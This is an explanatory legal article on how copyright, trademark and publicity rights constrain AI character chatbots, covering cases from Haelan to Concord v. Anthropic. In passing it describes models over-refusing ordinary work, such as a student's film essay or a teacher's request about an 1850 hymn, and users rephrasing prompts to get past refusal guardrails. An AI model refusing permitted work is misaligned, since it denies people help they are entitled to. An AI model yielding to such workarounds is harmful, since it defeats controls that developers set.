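# How rights holders and personality rights shape what AI characters say and do

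## The rights involved and how a claim reaches a model's output

An AI character is a chatbot, synthetic voice or video figure that presents itself as a particular fictional or real person, such as a film hero or a singer. Character.AI, among the best-known hosts, has an app that lets people write characters and talk to those written by others. Someone else already holds rights to many of the characters on such services. Studios own the copyright in their film and comic characters, and in many countries performers control at least some uses of their names, faces and voices. These rights holders, who may be people, estates or companies, can sue a developer or threaten to, and developers often change their products in response.

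Copyright exists to reward authors, and publicity rights exist largely so that well-known people can profit from their fame. Although neither was designed with chatbots in mind, both can change what an AI character says and does. They are therefore relevant to AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to act as their users or society would want.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old boy opens an AI character app and picks a starship captain from a recent film. Another user created the chatbot, without a licence from the studio. It has the captain's name, backstory and turns of phrase, and its synthetic voice sounds very much like the actor who played her. The actor is alive and still working. The boy and the chatbot first talk about space battles, but over some weeks the conversation becomes romantic, and then it moves to self-harm.

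The studio could object to the app's use of its character, the actor to the use of her voice, and the boy's parents to what the captain told their son. The studio and the actor would have their claims even if every reply had been kind and sensible. Only the parents' complaint concerns the harm in the conversation, and it is the hardest to bring.

### The studio: character copyright and trademark

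The US Copyright Act does not list characters among the things it protects. Courts added them case by case, and the usual test now comes from the Ninth Circuit's *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a ruling by the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Mark Towle built replicas of the Batmobile, as it looked in the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, and sold them for about $90,000 each. He argued that copyright did not protect the car. The judges disagreed and drew three requirements out of earlier cases:

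1. The character has physical as well as conceptual qualities.
2. It is drawn clearly enough that people recognise it wherever it appears, with consistent traits, though its looks may change.
3. It is especially distinctive and contains some unique elements of expression.

A magician in ordinary magician's dress fails the third requirement because he is a stock figure. James Bond passes, whichever actor plays him, because of traits such as his cold-bloodedness, taste for martinis and marksmanship. In an earlier case, the same court gave no weight to a film car called Eleanor being a yellow Mustang in one version and a silver Shelby in the remake. It relied instead on Eleanor's consistent role in ruining the heist.

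So much of what copyright protects in a character is a list of behavioural traits, and a person who writes a chatbot of the captain types in much the same list. The chatbot captain's lack of a body probably does not help the app, since the three requirements apply to the film character and not to the copy. The remaining question is whether the chatbot copied enough of her. *Infringement Through Imitation* (Herrera, 2026), a law-review note on character chatbots, concludes that they most likely infringe, but that it is still unclear whether platforms have to remove them.

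Only the owner of the copyright, or of an exclusive right under it, may sue. The owner is normally the studio and hardly ever the actor. The claim covers copying, adapting, distributing, displaying and performing the work. The main defence is fair use, for which a judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken, and the effect on the market. Parody can qualify, but does not always. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), which concerned a rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court held that even a commercial parody may be fair use. In 1978, however, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the Air Pirates, a group of cartoonists who had drawn Disney characters living in a promiscuous, drug-taking counterculture.

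A chatbot that portrays the captain faithfully is not mocking anything, and a faithful, courteous captain infringes at least as clearly as a debauched one. Fans might answer that they are making something of their own. Tomlinson, who studied three gaming fandoms and the users of two chatbot apps, describes these conversations as a new form of co-created fan fiction. A court could consider that when assessing the purpose of the use, but studios and platforms usually settle the matter without the fans.

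A trademark is a name, logo or image that identifies who made a product, and its owner can sue over uses likely to confuse buyers about that. Under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, a person can also claim false endorsement by arguing that a use misleads the public about who approves or sponsors a product. The studio could object to its logo on the chatbot's page, and the actor could object that users will think she agreed to lend her voice. A defendant may answer that it used the name only to refer to the actual product or person, or that the First Amendment protects its expressive work.

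Of these rights, trademark comes closest to protecting the user, since it is meant to keep buyers from being deceived. But it also takes the least effort to satisfy. A prominent "unofficial" label weakens a claim about confusion without changing anything in the conversation, though it does almost nothing against a copyright claim.

### The actor: publicity and personality rights

The right of publicity is a US state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name, likeness, voice or wider identity, and it varies by state. Long before generative AI, judges decided how broadly to define "identity" in disputes over robots and imitated voices. Pennsylvania's statute, for example, protects only people whose likeness has commercial value that they built through time, effort and money, and it offers them damages and injunctions. The actor would qualify there, but the boy probably would not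 if somebody made a chatbot of him.

Free expression is the usual defence, and it allows news, commentary, biography and much art to depict a real person without permission. California's courts also consider whether the defendant added enough creative material to turn the likeness into something new, which is hard to argue for a voice clone designed to be indistinguishable from the original.

China, India and much of Europe start from a less commercial idea, personality rights, which protect a person's name, image, voice and dignity. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, forbids faking someone's image with information technology, whether or not the faker sought a profit, and extends the rules on portraits to voices. A spouse, child or parent can act for someone who has died. The code has exceptions for uses such as news reporting and teaching. German law generally requires a person's consent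 before anyone publishes a portrait, and judges balance the subject's dignity against artistic and press freedom. India is a common-law country, but its courts also use the term personality rights, which they base on privacy, publicity and the law against passing off one's goods as another's.

The US Supreme Court once described the right of publicity as having little to do with feelings or reputation, and in many states its holder can sell it or leave it to heirs. Under China's Civil Code, nobody can transfer a personality right. An American actor who signs away her right of publicity may have no say over how a chatbot playing the captain talks to teenagers, unless she negotiated for one. A right grounded in dignity gives its holder a reason to care about what the chatbot says as well as the fee.

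### Why developers answer the letter

The first reason is money, because a copyright owner can choose an award within a range set by statute instead of proving what it lost (congressional notes in CounselStack's *17 U.S.C. · Chapter 5*). According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, the range is $750 to $30,000 per work, but the award can rise to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful or fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. Atkinson and Morrison (2024) explain in *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* that liability for direct infringement is strict, so it does not depend on what the defendant knew or intended.

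Statutory damages are awarded per work, not per copy or per conversation. If the captain appears in one film, a million chats with her still cost the app at most $150,000. A studio with 200 infringed films could ask for $30 million. The threat therefore grows with the size of the catalogue, so a claim from Disney is a serious risk and one from a novelist with a single book is a fairly small one. The best example of the upper end is a dispute over training data rather than characters, in which the AI company Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle with authors and publishers over pirated books, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Copyright and AI Battle for the Future*.

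An injunction can harm a company more than a fine. A federal judge can order the company to stop infringing, and the order applies throughout the United States. After a final judgment, the court may also order the destruction of infringing copies and the articles used to make them. Developers would presumably prefer not to have a court decide whether a trained model is such an article. The court may also order the loser to pay the winner's legal costs.

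All this assumes that the company, not the user who wrote the captain, is the infringer. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed liability for other people's infringement in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose subscribers pirated music. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a party is now liable for contributing to another's infringement only if it intended to, either by inducing the infringement or by offering a service tailored to it. AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* concludes that AI developers are now unlikely to face this kind of liability for what users generate on their own initiative. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal dispute that reading. In a suit against the image generator Midjourney, they argue that claims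 over the deliberate promotion of infringement survive *Cox*, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

A studio can also claim that the company infringed directly, because the company's own model wrote the captain's lines. Herrera similarly places responsibility on the platform as the party that generates, distributes and controls the characters. Alternatively, the studio can claim vicarious liability, which requires that the company could control the infringement and profited directly from it. Atkinson and Morrison point out that a firm hosting a model can probably add guardrails, which helps establish control, and that users' payments may supply the profit.

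Most disputes never reach a court, because the law offers a cheaper procedure called notice and takedown. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the steps. The owner sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the work and the offending material. The platform promptly removes the material and tells the user who posted it. That user can send a counter-notice, under penalty of perjury, giving a name and address and accepting the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform then restores the material after ten to fourteen business days unless the owner sues. Few hobbyists will probably file a counter-notice against a Hollywood studio to restore a character. Platforms don't have to comply with the procedure, but those that do get a safe harbour, which protects them from damages over what users post.

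Takedown is quick, but a host has to remove only what an owner reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* explains that the host has no duty to monitor for other infringing material, so a second user can post the captain again an hour later. The actor cannot use the procedure if her only complaint is that she is the person depicted, because only copyright owners and their agents may send notices. The safe harbour covers material a platform stores at a user's direction, a description that fits the captain's written profile much better than the replies the model generates. *Cox* may also have made complying somewhat less urgent. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) notes the Court's view that the safe harbour creates defences and does not itself impose liability. A platform that thinks its users are the only infringers has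 less to fear from ignoring a notice than it had a year earlier.

### The exception in Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post. It has ended many lawsuits over online harm at an early stage. Congress excluded several areas of law from it, including "any law pertaining to intellectual property". *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Publicity Rights Claims* (Goldman, 2021) explains that a website therefore cannot use Section 230 to block an intellectual-property suit over third-party content. Section 230 does not block the studio's copyright claim anywhere in the country, but whether it blocks the actor's claim depends on where she sues.

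In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal intellectual property law. The court reasoned that state intellectual property laws differ widely in name, scope and purpose. Because a website is visible in every state at once, a broader reading would let any one state's definition of intellectual property shrink a national immunity. The right of publicity claim failed because it arose under state law.

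In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, disagreed with the Ninth Circuit. Someone photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster, in a convenience store without her knowledge, and the picture appeared in a Facebook advertisement for a dating app. Two of the three judges held that "any law" includes state law, because Congress had specified federal or state law elsewhere in the same subsection when it wanted to. They also concluded that the right of publicity counts as intellectual property, because leading legal dictionaries list it as such and it closely resembles trademark. They stressed that the ruling was narrow, since it concerned one state's statute and a commercial advertisement. Judge Cowen dissented, largely on the Ninth Circuit's grounds, and objected that his colleagues had created a split between the courts where none existed.

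Many AI companies are headquartered in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. An actor suing there has good reason to add a federal false-endorsement claim, which is far more likely to count as federal intellectual property. She can also argue that Section 230 doesn't apply at all, because it protects a company only from liability for information someone else provided, and the company's own model generated the text and voice of the replies. The parents can make this argument too.

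The parents need it more, because they have no exception to rely on and their own claim is much harder to prove. Atkinson and Morrison list what a plaintiff must show in negligence, the ordinary claim for careless harm: that the company owed a duty to act with reasonable care, that it acted unreasonably, that this caused the harm, and that the harm was real. Causation is the hardest to show, because the company will point to anything other than the captain that might explain the boy's distress, such as his school, his friends, or his medical history. The studio, by comparison, has to show that it owns the character and that the app copied her, and it can prove a fair amount of that with screenshots.

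A court can compensate the parents for medical costs, suffering and emotional distress and can add punitive damages, so one verdict could easily exceed what a studio collects for one film. But the parents have no guaranteed minimum award, and they may need years of expert evidence to make their threat as credible as the studio's is when its letter arrives. Families have still sued, and their lawsuits have affected the whole industry.

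### Where a developer can act

A developer that receives a claim can respond at several points in its product. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the making of generative AI into eight stages: original creative works, data, training datasets, training, fine-tuning, deployment, generation and alignment. Alignment here means adjusting the model and the system around it to better meet people's needs, including safety and legal compliance. People make choices with legal consequences at every stage. Five points matter most for the starship captain.

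The deepest layer is the training data. A developer could drop the film's script, stills and fan encyclopaedias and train again, at great expense. The effect is limited, because the captain also appears in reviews, forum threads and merchandise listings. Image models in particular tend to memorise whatever recurs many times in the data under one distinctive label, as famous characters do. Lawsuits can still expose the training data. A court order of September 29, 2026, in the studios' case against Midjourney, covers the image and video data behind five generations of its models, v4 to v8. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney must copy all of it into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control.

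Fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected examples, can teach an already trained model to decline to play the captain or to offer an original character instead. This behavior tends to extend to requests worded in new ways, but it can also extend too far, so that the model refuses to help a student with an essay about the film.

System instructions are text that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. A developer can add or delete a rule such as "Do not speak as characters owned by this studio" in a minute. Persistent users can often get a model to break such a rule.

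An input filter checks what the user typed, such as the captain's name. An output filter checks the model's reply or compares the generated voice with recordings of the actor. A name filter misses a prompt that describes a scarred woman commanding a starship and includes her favourite oath, even though, under the reasoning in *Towle*, those consistent traits are much of what the studio owns.

Finally, the developer can delete the captain from the public list of characters. This is fast and the studio's lawyers can see it, but the model remains as capable of playing her as before. The other four responses are controls at or close to the level of the model. They restrict it through training, instructions or filters, and apply no matter who asks or what the character's page is called.

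None of the five addresses the talk of self-harm if it is used only to satisfy the studio, because the boy can have the same conversation with an invented captain that no one owns.

### What would count as alignment

A de facto alignment mechanism is an outside pressure that in practice steers AI behaviour towards what users or society need, even if that isn't its purpose. Insurance premiums or bad press might work that way. A rights holder's claim must meet four conditions to qualify.

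A claim reaches a model's output only when it changes the AI's behaviour. A company can respond to a claim by paying for a licence or adding a disclaimer without changing how the captain talks.

The change has to cover cases that nobody complained about. Rights holders look for their own property, and most of the people an AI character might harm are talking to characters that no studio or actor will search for.

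It has to serve users. A studio can equally object to a captain who persuaded the boy to call a helpline. Removing the captain may take away a harmless pastime or a piece of writing that someone cared about.

Any restriction that results from a claim also has to last. Users re-upload characters under new spellings, a developer may drop a filter when it releases its next model, and a studio can sign a licensing deal that brings back a character its lawyers had removed.

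## Robots, imitated voices and an AI companion app in court, 1953–2022

The American right of publicity dates from a dispute between two chewing-gum companies over photographs of baseball players. Haelan Laboratories had exclusive contracts to use certain players' pictures with its gum. Topps, a rival, knew about these contracts and persuaded some of the same players to sign with it too. When Haelan sued, Topps argued that the contracts gave Haelan no right it could enforce against Topps. On this argument, New York's privacy statute protected only a player's feelings, which he could not sell, so each contract was only the player's promise not to sue Haelan.

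Judge Frank (1953), in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.*, rejected that argument for a majority of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. He wrote that a person also has a "right of publicity", separate from privacy, in the publicity value of his photograph, and can grant it exclusively to someone else. He reasoned that ballplayers and actors were rarely hurt by seeing their faces in advertisements but would be hurt by losing the income, and that an advertiser would pay little for a picture its competitors could also use. One of the three judges declined to join that part and would have dealt only with the broken contracts. No player was a party to the case, so the new right first benefited a company that had acquired it from someone else.

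### A voice that belonged to someone else

Frank's right covered photographs. In 1974 the Ninth Circuit let the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher sue over a cigarette commercial that showed his car. Viewers could not make out his face, and the advertiser had changed the car's number, but some people recognised the car's markings and concluded that he was endorsing the cigarettes.

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made nineteen commercials around popular songs of the seventies. It tried to hire the original performers, but failed in ten cases and used imitators. Bette Midler's manager refused as soon as he heard that the agency wanted her for a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Friends of Hedwig's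 thought Midler was singing in the commercial.

Young & Rubicam had a licence for the song, and federal copyright law lets one singer imitate another's recording. California's publicity statute did not help Midler either, because it covers the use of a person's own voice, and the commercial used Hedwig's. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, Judge Noonan (1988) relied instead on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. He reasoned that a voice is as personal as a face, and that the agency had shown what Midler's was worth by asking for it and then paying for a copy. His holding applies only when someone deliberately imitates the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product. Midler won $400,000 from the agency, and the Supreme Court left that judgment in place in 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling*.

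The phone call in *Midler* is awkward for companies that make synthetic voices, because an offer that a performer declines becomes evidence against anyone who then imitates her. It shows that the imitator wanted her in particular and that she said no. A company that had never heard of the singer would have a much better defence.

### The robot in the wig

Vanna White turned the letters on *Wheel of Fortune*, a television game show with an estimated forty million daily viewers. Samsung ran a series of magazine advertisements with jokes about the future, and one showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewellery beside the show's game board. The caption read "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Samsung had paid the other celebrities in the series, but it did not pay White, who had not agreed to the advertisement.

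In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.*, Judge Goodwin (1992) accepted that a metal robot was not White's "likeness" under the California statute, but held that the common-law right protects a celebrity's identity however an advertiser appropriates it. He wrote that if judges listed nine forbidden methods, a clever advertiser would think of a tenth. Many women have blond hair and wear long gowns, but only White did so while turning letters on the *Wheel of Fortune* set, and the defendants themselves called it the "Vanna White" ad. Goodwin also sent her false-endorsement claim to a jury. He gave little weight to the parody defence because the ad's main message was to buy a Samsung video recorder. The jury later awarded White about $400,000.

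Judge Alarcon, who dissented in part, thought his colleagues had confused White with her job. The gown and the game board went with the role of hostess, and any successor would remind viewers of her. He also pointed out that nobody would mistake a metal robot for White, whereas audiences in the earlier cases could have believed that the celebrity took part. Hedwig fooled people, and Motschenbacher really was in the car.

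If Alarcon was right, a clear notice that users are talking to an AI chatbot would help considerably in defeating a publicity claim. Under Goodwin's rule it would help very little, since everyone who saw Samsung's robot already knew it was a robot.

The full court declined to rehear the case. Dissenting in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.*, Judge Kozinski (1993) argued that intellectual property law had always barred particular kinds of copying and left the public free to do the rest. Anyone may write a novel about an idealistic young prosecutor on trial for a crime he didn't commit, even if it reminds readers of *Presumed Innocent*. In his view, the majority had made it unlawful for an advertiser merely to remind people of a celebrity. Copyright expires, does not cover ideas and allows fair use, but he found no such limits on White's new right.

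He also expected the right to conflict with copyright. Nobody can parody *Star Wars* without a mock Luke Skywalker, and therefore a mock Mark Hamill, so each actor in a film could block parodies that copyright law permits and new works that the copyright owner licenses. And because a Californian celebrity's right applies to conduct in every state, California's rule would also bind artists in states that had chosen a narrower one.

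*White* was about an advertisement, which gets less constitutional protection than a novel or a film, and Kozinski perhaps gave that too little weight. But his worry applies more strongly to chatbots. A user who types "a glamorous hostess who turns letters on a quiz show" has used no name, face or voice, yet every conversation that follows may bring White to mind. To be safe from claims like hers, a developer would have to block that whole type of character, even though most people using such characters had never thought of her.

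### Norm, Cliff, Hank and Bob

The owner of the game show was not a party in *White*, but in *Wendt v. Host International* the copyright owner opposed the actors, so the judges had to deal with the conflict Kozinski had predicted.

*Cheers* was a television comedy set in a Boston bar. George Wendt played Norm, a fat and often unemployed accountant, and John Ratzenberger played Cliff, a postman who claimed to know everything. No one else ever played either part. Paramount, which owned the copyright, licensed Host International to open *Cheers* bars in airports, and Host seated two life-size animatronic figures at the counter, one fat and the other in a postman's uniform. They slumped forward and every few minutes sat up, looked at each other and chatted, according to Mental Floss' *Bar Fight*. A Host spokesman claimed in 1992 that the *Cheers* theme doubled an airport bar's revenue, and in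 Detroit revenue rose from $500,000 in 1990 to $1.5 million the next year.

Wendt and Ratzenberger had refused to license their likenesses. Host went ahead anyway but changed the figures' names to "Hank" and "Bob", apparently hoping to avoid a lawsuit. The actors sued in January 1993 for violating their rights of publicity and for false endorsement.

According to *"It's a Little Known Fact" That Copyright Law Is in Conflict* (O'Connor, 2010), the trial court compared photographs of the men with photographs of the robots and ruled for Host without a trial. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back because the trial court should have compared the actual robots with the actual men. The trial court then inspected both and found no resemblance, except that one robot, like one of the actors, was heavier than the other. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit reversed again and said that a jury should decide.

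Paramount argued that customers who saw the figures thought of Norm and Cliff, and that it owned those characters. It said the figures were a new work based on its programme, like a sequel or a poster, and that federal copyright law should override any state right that got in the way. The actors agreed that they had no rights in the characters. But Host had called the figures Hank and Bob to protect itself, and the actors used those names to argue that the figures were valuable to Host because they looked like Wendt and Ratzenberger.

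The Ninth Circuit sided with the actors on the legal questions, holding that an actor who becomes famous in a role does not give up control over the commercial use of his own features. Copyright law did not override the actors' claim, because they would have to prove commercial use of their identities, which a copyright claim does not require. They were also not trying to stop Paramount from showing *Cheers*. On false endorsement, the judges said the trial court should have admitted the actors' surveys of consumer confusion, and they gave weight to evidence that people had commented to the actors on the resemblance.

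O'Connor finds that last piece of evidence weak, since nobody established whether those people had recognised Wendt or Norm. She uses the legal writer Peter Yu's distinction between an actor's human persona, which includes his face, voice and mannerisms, and the fictional persona that writers create. Under this distinction, the starship captain's backstory, favourite oath and way of giving orders would belong to the studio, while her face and the sound of her voice would belong to the actor. Other things would be harder to place, such as an unscripted pause before a joke.

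The full court again refused to rehear the case. In his second dissent, in *Wendt v. Host International, Inc.* (1999), Kozinski wrote that the two sides were claiming the same rights and that federal law gave those rights to Paramount. Otherwise, a producer who replaced an actor in a spin-off would have to find someone who looked and sounded entirely different. He cited a Seventh Circuit case in which baseball players could not use their publicity rights to block telecasts that their clubs owned. He thought that if Wendt and Ratzenberger had wanted a say over later uses of Norm and Cliff, they should have bargained for it. That is a reasonable demand of an actor negotiating today, but less so of two men who joined a sitcom in the early 1980s and had little reason to anticipate robots.

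In 2000 the Supreme Court declined to hear Paramount's appeal, which cleared the way for a jury trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Paramount's Claim for Character Ownership in 'Cheers' Case Rejected*. The parties settled the next year, and Paramount's lawyer would not disclose the terms, The Irish Times reported in *'Cheers' actors settle case against Paramount on look-alike robots*. No jury decided whether the robots depicted the actors, but the ruling that a studio's licence may not be enough still stands.

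An AI character can have two owners in the same way. A developer with the studio's licence for the captain may still need the actor's consent to use her voice, and the actor cannot license the captain. The studio might want the captain in as many apps as will pay, while the actor might not want a copy of her voice used to flirt with strangers, or might want a larger fee. If either refuses, the developer has to drop the voice or the character, and the people who talk to the captain have no say in the decision.

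### Can a chatbot improvise its way out?

In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court supplied one of the limits that Kozinski had found missing. Saderup, an artist, sold lithographs and T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, and the company that held the dead comedians' publicity rights sued him. To balance those rights against free speech, the court borrowed an idea from fair use. The artist wins if the celebrity is only raw material for something new, but loses if the depiction is the "very sum and substance" of the work. In a close case, a judge can also consider whether the work sells mainly because of the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because his drawing, though skilled, showed the Stooges as they were. Two years later, the same court ruled for a comic-book publisher that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villains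 who were half worm.

Two appeals courts applied this transformative-use test to interactive software in 2013. Ryan Hart and Sam Keller, former college quarterbacks, had each sued Electronic Arts over its *NCAA Football* games. The games left out players' names but included avatars that matched real players in details such as jersey number, height and weight. Electronic Arts argued that the games were transformative because they surrounded the avatars with original art and programming and let users alter them. The Third Circuit in Hart's case and the Ninth in Keller's both rejected this defence, each by two votes to one. The majorities focused on the avatars, which did what the real players were known for, in the same setting. The Third Circuit added that if letting users alter an avatar were enough, a company could copy anyone's likeness by including an editing feature. Both dissenters would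 have considered the game as a whole.

Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot of a living comedian that makes up new jokes in her style. A judge might first have to decide what sort of product this is. State publicity laws typically deal with commercial uses such as advertisements and merchandise, according to Sheffner's *From Merchandise to Movies* (2026), and the company would argue that its chatbot is closer to a novel. That argument would not settle the case, because the court would still apply the transformative-use test. Electronic Arts lost under that test even though video games are also protected expression.

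If removing the comedian would leave an ordinary chatbot that tells jokes, then she is the substance of the product. It would probably not help the company that she never said any of the chatbot's lines. Hart never made most of the passes that his avatar threw, but this did not help Electronic Arts, because the avatar was still playing college football. In 2011 a California appeals court took a similar view in *No Doubt v. Activision*, where players could make digital versions of a rock band perform other artists' songs. New jokes in the comedian's usual manner look much like new passes by Hart's avatar. The company would do better if its chatbot portrayed her as a medieval tax inspector or made fun of her.

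The company could also point to its users, who steer the conversation and may have invented a new life for the comedian. The point about editing menus works against this argument, because the company is selling her identity and leaving the invention to its customers. The last consideration is her fame. If people find the chatbot by searching for her name, that also counts against the company.

A faithful imitation would therefore probably lose in court, however much it improvises. The avatars in these cases did not compose their own speech, though, and a judge who shared the dissenters' view could treat a model's sentences as the creative contribution that Saderup's drawing lacked. The test also gives developers an odd incentive to make the comedian less like herself, because doing so reduces their legal risk. Making her crueller would count as a change just as much as making her kinder.

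### The Beijing companion app

A Chinese case involved a bookkeeping app with a feature much closer to today's AI characters. Users could create an "AI companion", choose its name, picture and relationship to them, and set what the two would call each other. They could also "train" it by supplying pictures and text for it to use in conversation. Companions with the name and face of a well-known public figure appeared in the app without his consent. The Supreme People's Court, which published the case as a model for other judges in April 2022, identifies him only by the surname He. The company's algorithms offered the character to many other users, who uploaded large numbers of reaction images made from pictures of him.

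The Beijing Internet Court held the company responsible even though it accepted the company's best argument, that users had supplied the material. The company's product design and algorithms had encouraged and organised the uploads, which made the app's central feature work, so the court treated it as a provider of content rather than a neutral provider of technology. The ruling goes further than the usual argument against a chatbot company, that its own model wrote the replies, because users had supplied much of what this companion said and showed.

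The court found that the company had infringed three of He's rights under the Civil Code: his rights in his name and his portrait, and the general personality right, which covers interests arising from personal freedom and dignity. By combining his name, face and character traits, the app had made a virtual version of the whole man. Strangers could then assign it a relationship with them, call it whatever they liked and train it, while feeling that they were dealing with the real He. The court ordered the company to apologise and to pay him about 200,000 yuan for financial loss and emotional distress.

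The dignity finding has no real counterpart in the American cases. Ford's agency could have avoided the wrong by paying Midler, if she had agreed. The Beijing court faulted the company partly for what its app let users do with the character based on He. That gives companies some reason to restrict the interactions themselves, for instance by stopping users from making a real person their romantic partner. The same reasoning would apply to anyone whose name and face users put into such an app, including people who never complained.

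Even so, the case was about He's dignity. Haelan was protecting its contracts, Midler and White the market value of their identities, and the *Cheers* actors their control over copies of themselves. Michael Madow, a legal scholar critical of the right of publicity, objects that it redistributes wealth upwards, and most of the people who won these cases were already famous. None of the cases was decided on harm to an audience. Even in a false-endorsement claim, the celebrity sues and collects the damages. One couple reportedly became so absorbed in the *Cheers* robots that they missed their flight, but the lawsuit was about the robots' resemblance to the actors.

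## The first claims against generative models and the controls that followed, 2023–early 2025

On October 18, 2023, eight music publishers, including parts of Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO, sued Anthropic for training its chatbot, Claude, on lyrics they owned and for letting Claude repeat them to anyone who asked. The publishers listed 500 songs. The dispute was about lyrics rather than characters, but it left an unusually full public record of how a legal claim becomes a rule that a model follows.

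### An order about guardrails

A month later the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a lawsuit is under way. They waited more than a year for an answer, partly because the Tennessee court where they had sued decided it had no power over Anthropic and sent the case to California. According to the *Declaration of Jared Kaplan* (2024), by Anthropic's chief science officer, the publishers wanted Anthropic to keep the guardrails that stopped Claude from giving out the lyrics and to stop using the lyrics to train new models. Anthropic agreed to keep the guardrails but fought the ban on training.

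The two sides put their agreement in a stipulation, which became a court order when Judge Eumi Lee signed it on January 2, 2025. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails on its current models and products, and to apply consistent ones to the text input and output of any new model. Anthropic may change the guardrails as long as it doesn't make them materially less effective.

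If the publishers find Claude still reproducing their lyrics or writing something derived from them, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must respond quickly, investigate, and eventually either explain in detail when and how it will deal with the problem or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can also go to the judge, who can enforce the agreement. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. The publishers called the agreement "a positive step forward" but continued the lawsuit, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic reaches agreement with music publishers over AI copyright dispute*.

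This agreement covers Anthropic's future models as well as its current ones, so the company can't quietly drop the protection when it releases a new Claude. An ordinary takedown notice, by contrast, removes one item and leaves the host free to accept the next copy.

The agreement has gaps, though. The parties did not say how well the guardrails had to work, so a judge would have to assess any decline without an agreed baseline. The publishers can report failures only for lyrics they own or control, and only while the lawsuit lasts. The procedure is not open to a poet whose work Claude recites, or to a teacher whom Claude refuses to help with a hymn from 1850. Anthropic would not breach the agreement by refusing the teacher.

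### How a model learns to refuse

Anthropic had some guardrails before the lawsuit. According to Kaplan, a user apparently working for the publishers asked Claude on October 3, 2023 for the lyrics to "Chasing After You", a country duet. Claude declined, citing copyright, and offered a short summary. But in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers state that their investigators obtained word-for-word or nearly word-for-word lyrics to all 499 songs still in the case by asking for them directly, and that Claude also produced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct prompts.

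Both accounts can be true, because a guardrail that works on one request may fail on the next, and because Anthropic strengthened its guardrails after the publishers sued. Kaplan declared in August 2024 that, as far as he knew, the publishers had cited no new examples since then.

Anthropic builds Claude by first training a neural network to find patterns in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Kaplan says the company did not seek out the 500 songs, which probably arrived with ordinary web pages. A model may memorise words that appear on many pages, as popular lyrics do. Anthropic tries to remove duplicates for this reason, but some get through. At this stage a model will complete a famous chorus for much the same reason it will complete a proverb, and the guardrails have to overcome this tendency.

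Anthropic then fine-tunes the model with a method it calls constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles, including one that forbids copyright infringement. In the version Anthropic published in 2022, the model drafts an answer to a troublesome request, checks the draft against a principle, criticises it and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that fits the principle better, and the researchers use those choices as rewards. After many such examples, the model's most likely reply to a request for lyrics is to decline.

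Kaplan describes this as part of training Claude to be harmless, which also covers avoiding dangerous and offensive answers. Anthropic therefore handles copyright through the same training it uses for safety. The publishers' lawsuit cannot account for all of this, because Claude was already refusing some requests before they sued.

The main weakness of refusal training is that it leaves the memorised lyrics in the model, so a person who finds the right phrasing may get them out. Kaplan argues that Anthropic cannot make a model forget one text without retraining it. He also says that removing songs before training would be very burdensome, since lyrics can turn up anywhere on the web, and virtually impossible for the publishers' whole catalogue of millions of constantly changing titles. Anthropic offered this evidence in its own defence, but finding every copy of a popular song on the internet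 is indeed difficult.

Developers therefore also use checks outside the model. One is a classifier, a second model that sorts text into categories and can be applied to requests, replies or both. Anthropic also built filters for the 500 songs in the complaint. A filter that compares each answer with stored lyrics will catch a verse no matter how the user obtained it, but it can miss a translation or loose paraphrase, and it doesn't cover songs that are not on the list. Anthropic kept most of the technical details out of the public record, which hides them from people who want to get around the guardrails or check them.

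### The guardrails become evidence

In March 2025 Judge Lee refused to ban Anthropic from training on the lyrics because she found that money could make up for any harm, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). She also dismissed the publishers' claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the publishers had not shown that any users had obtained the lyrics, or that Anthropic knew or should have known about it.

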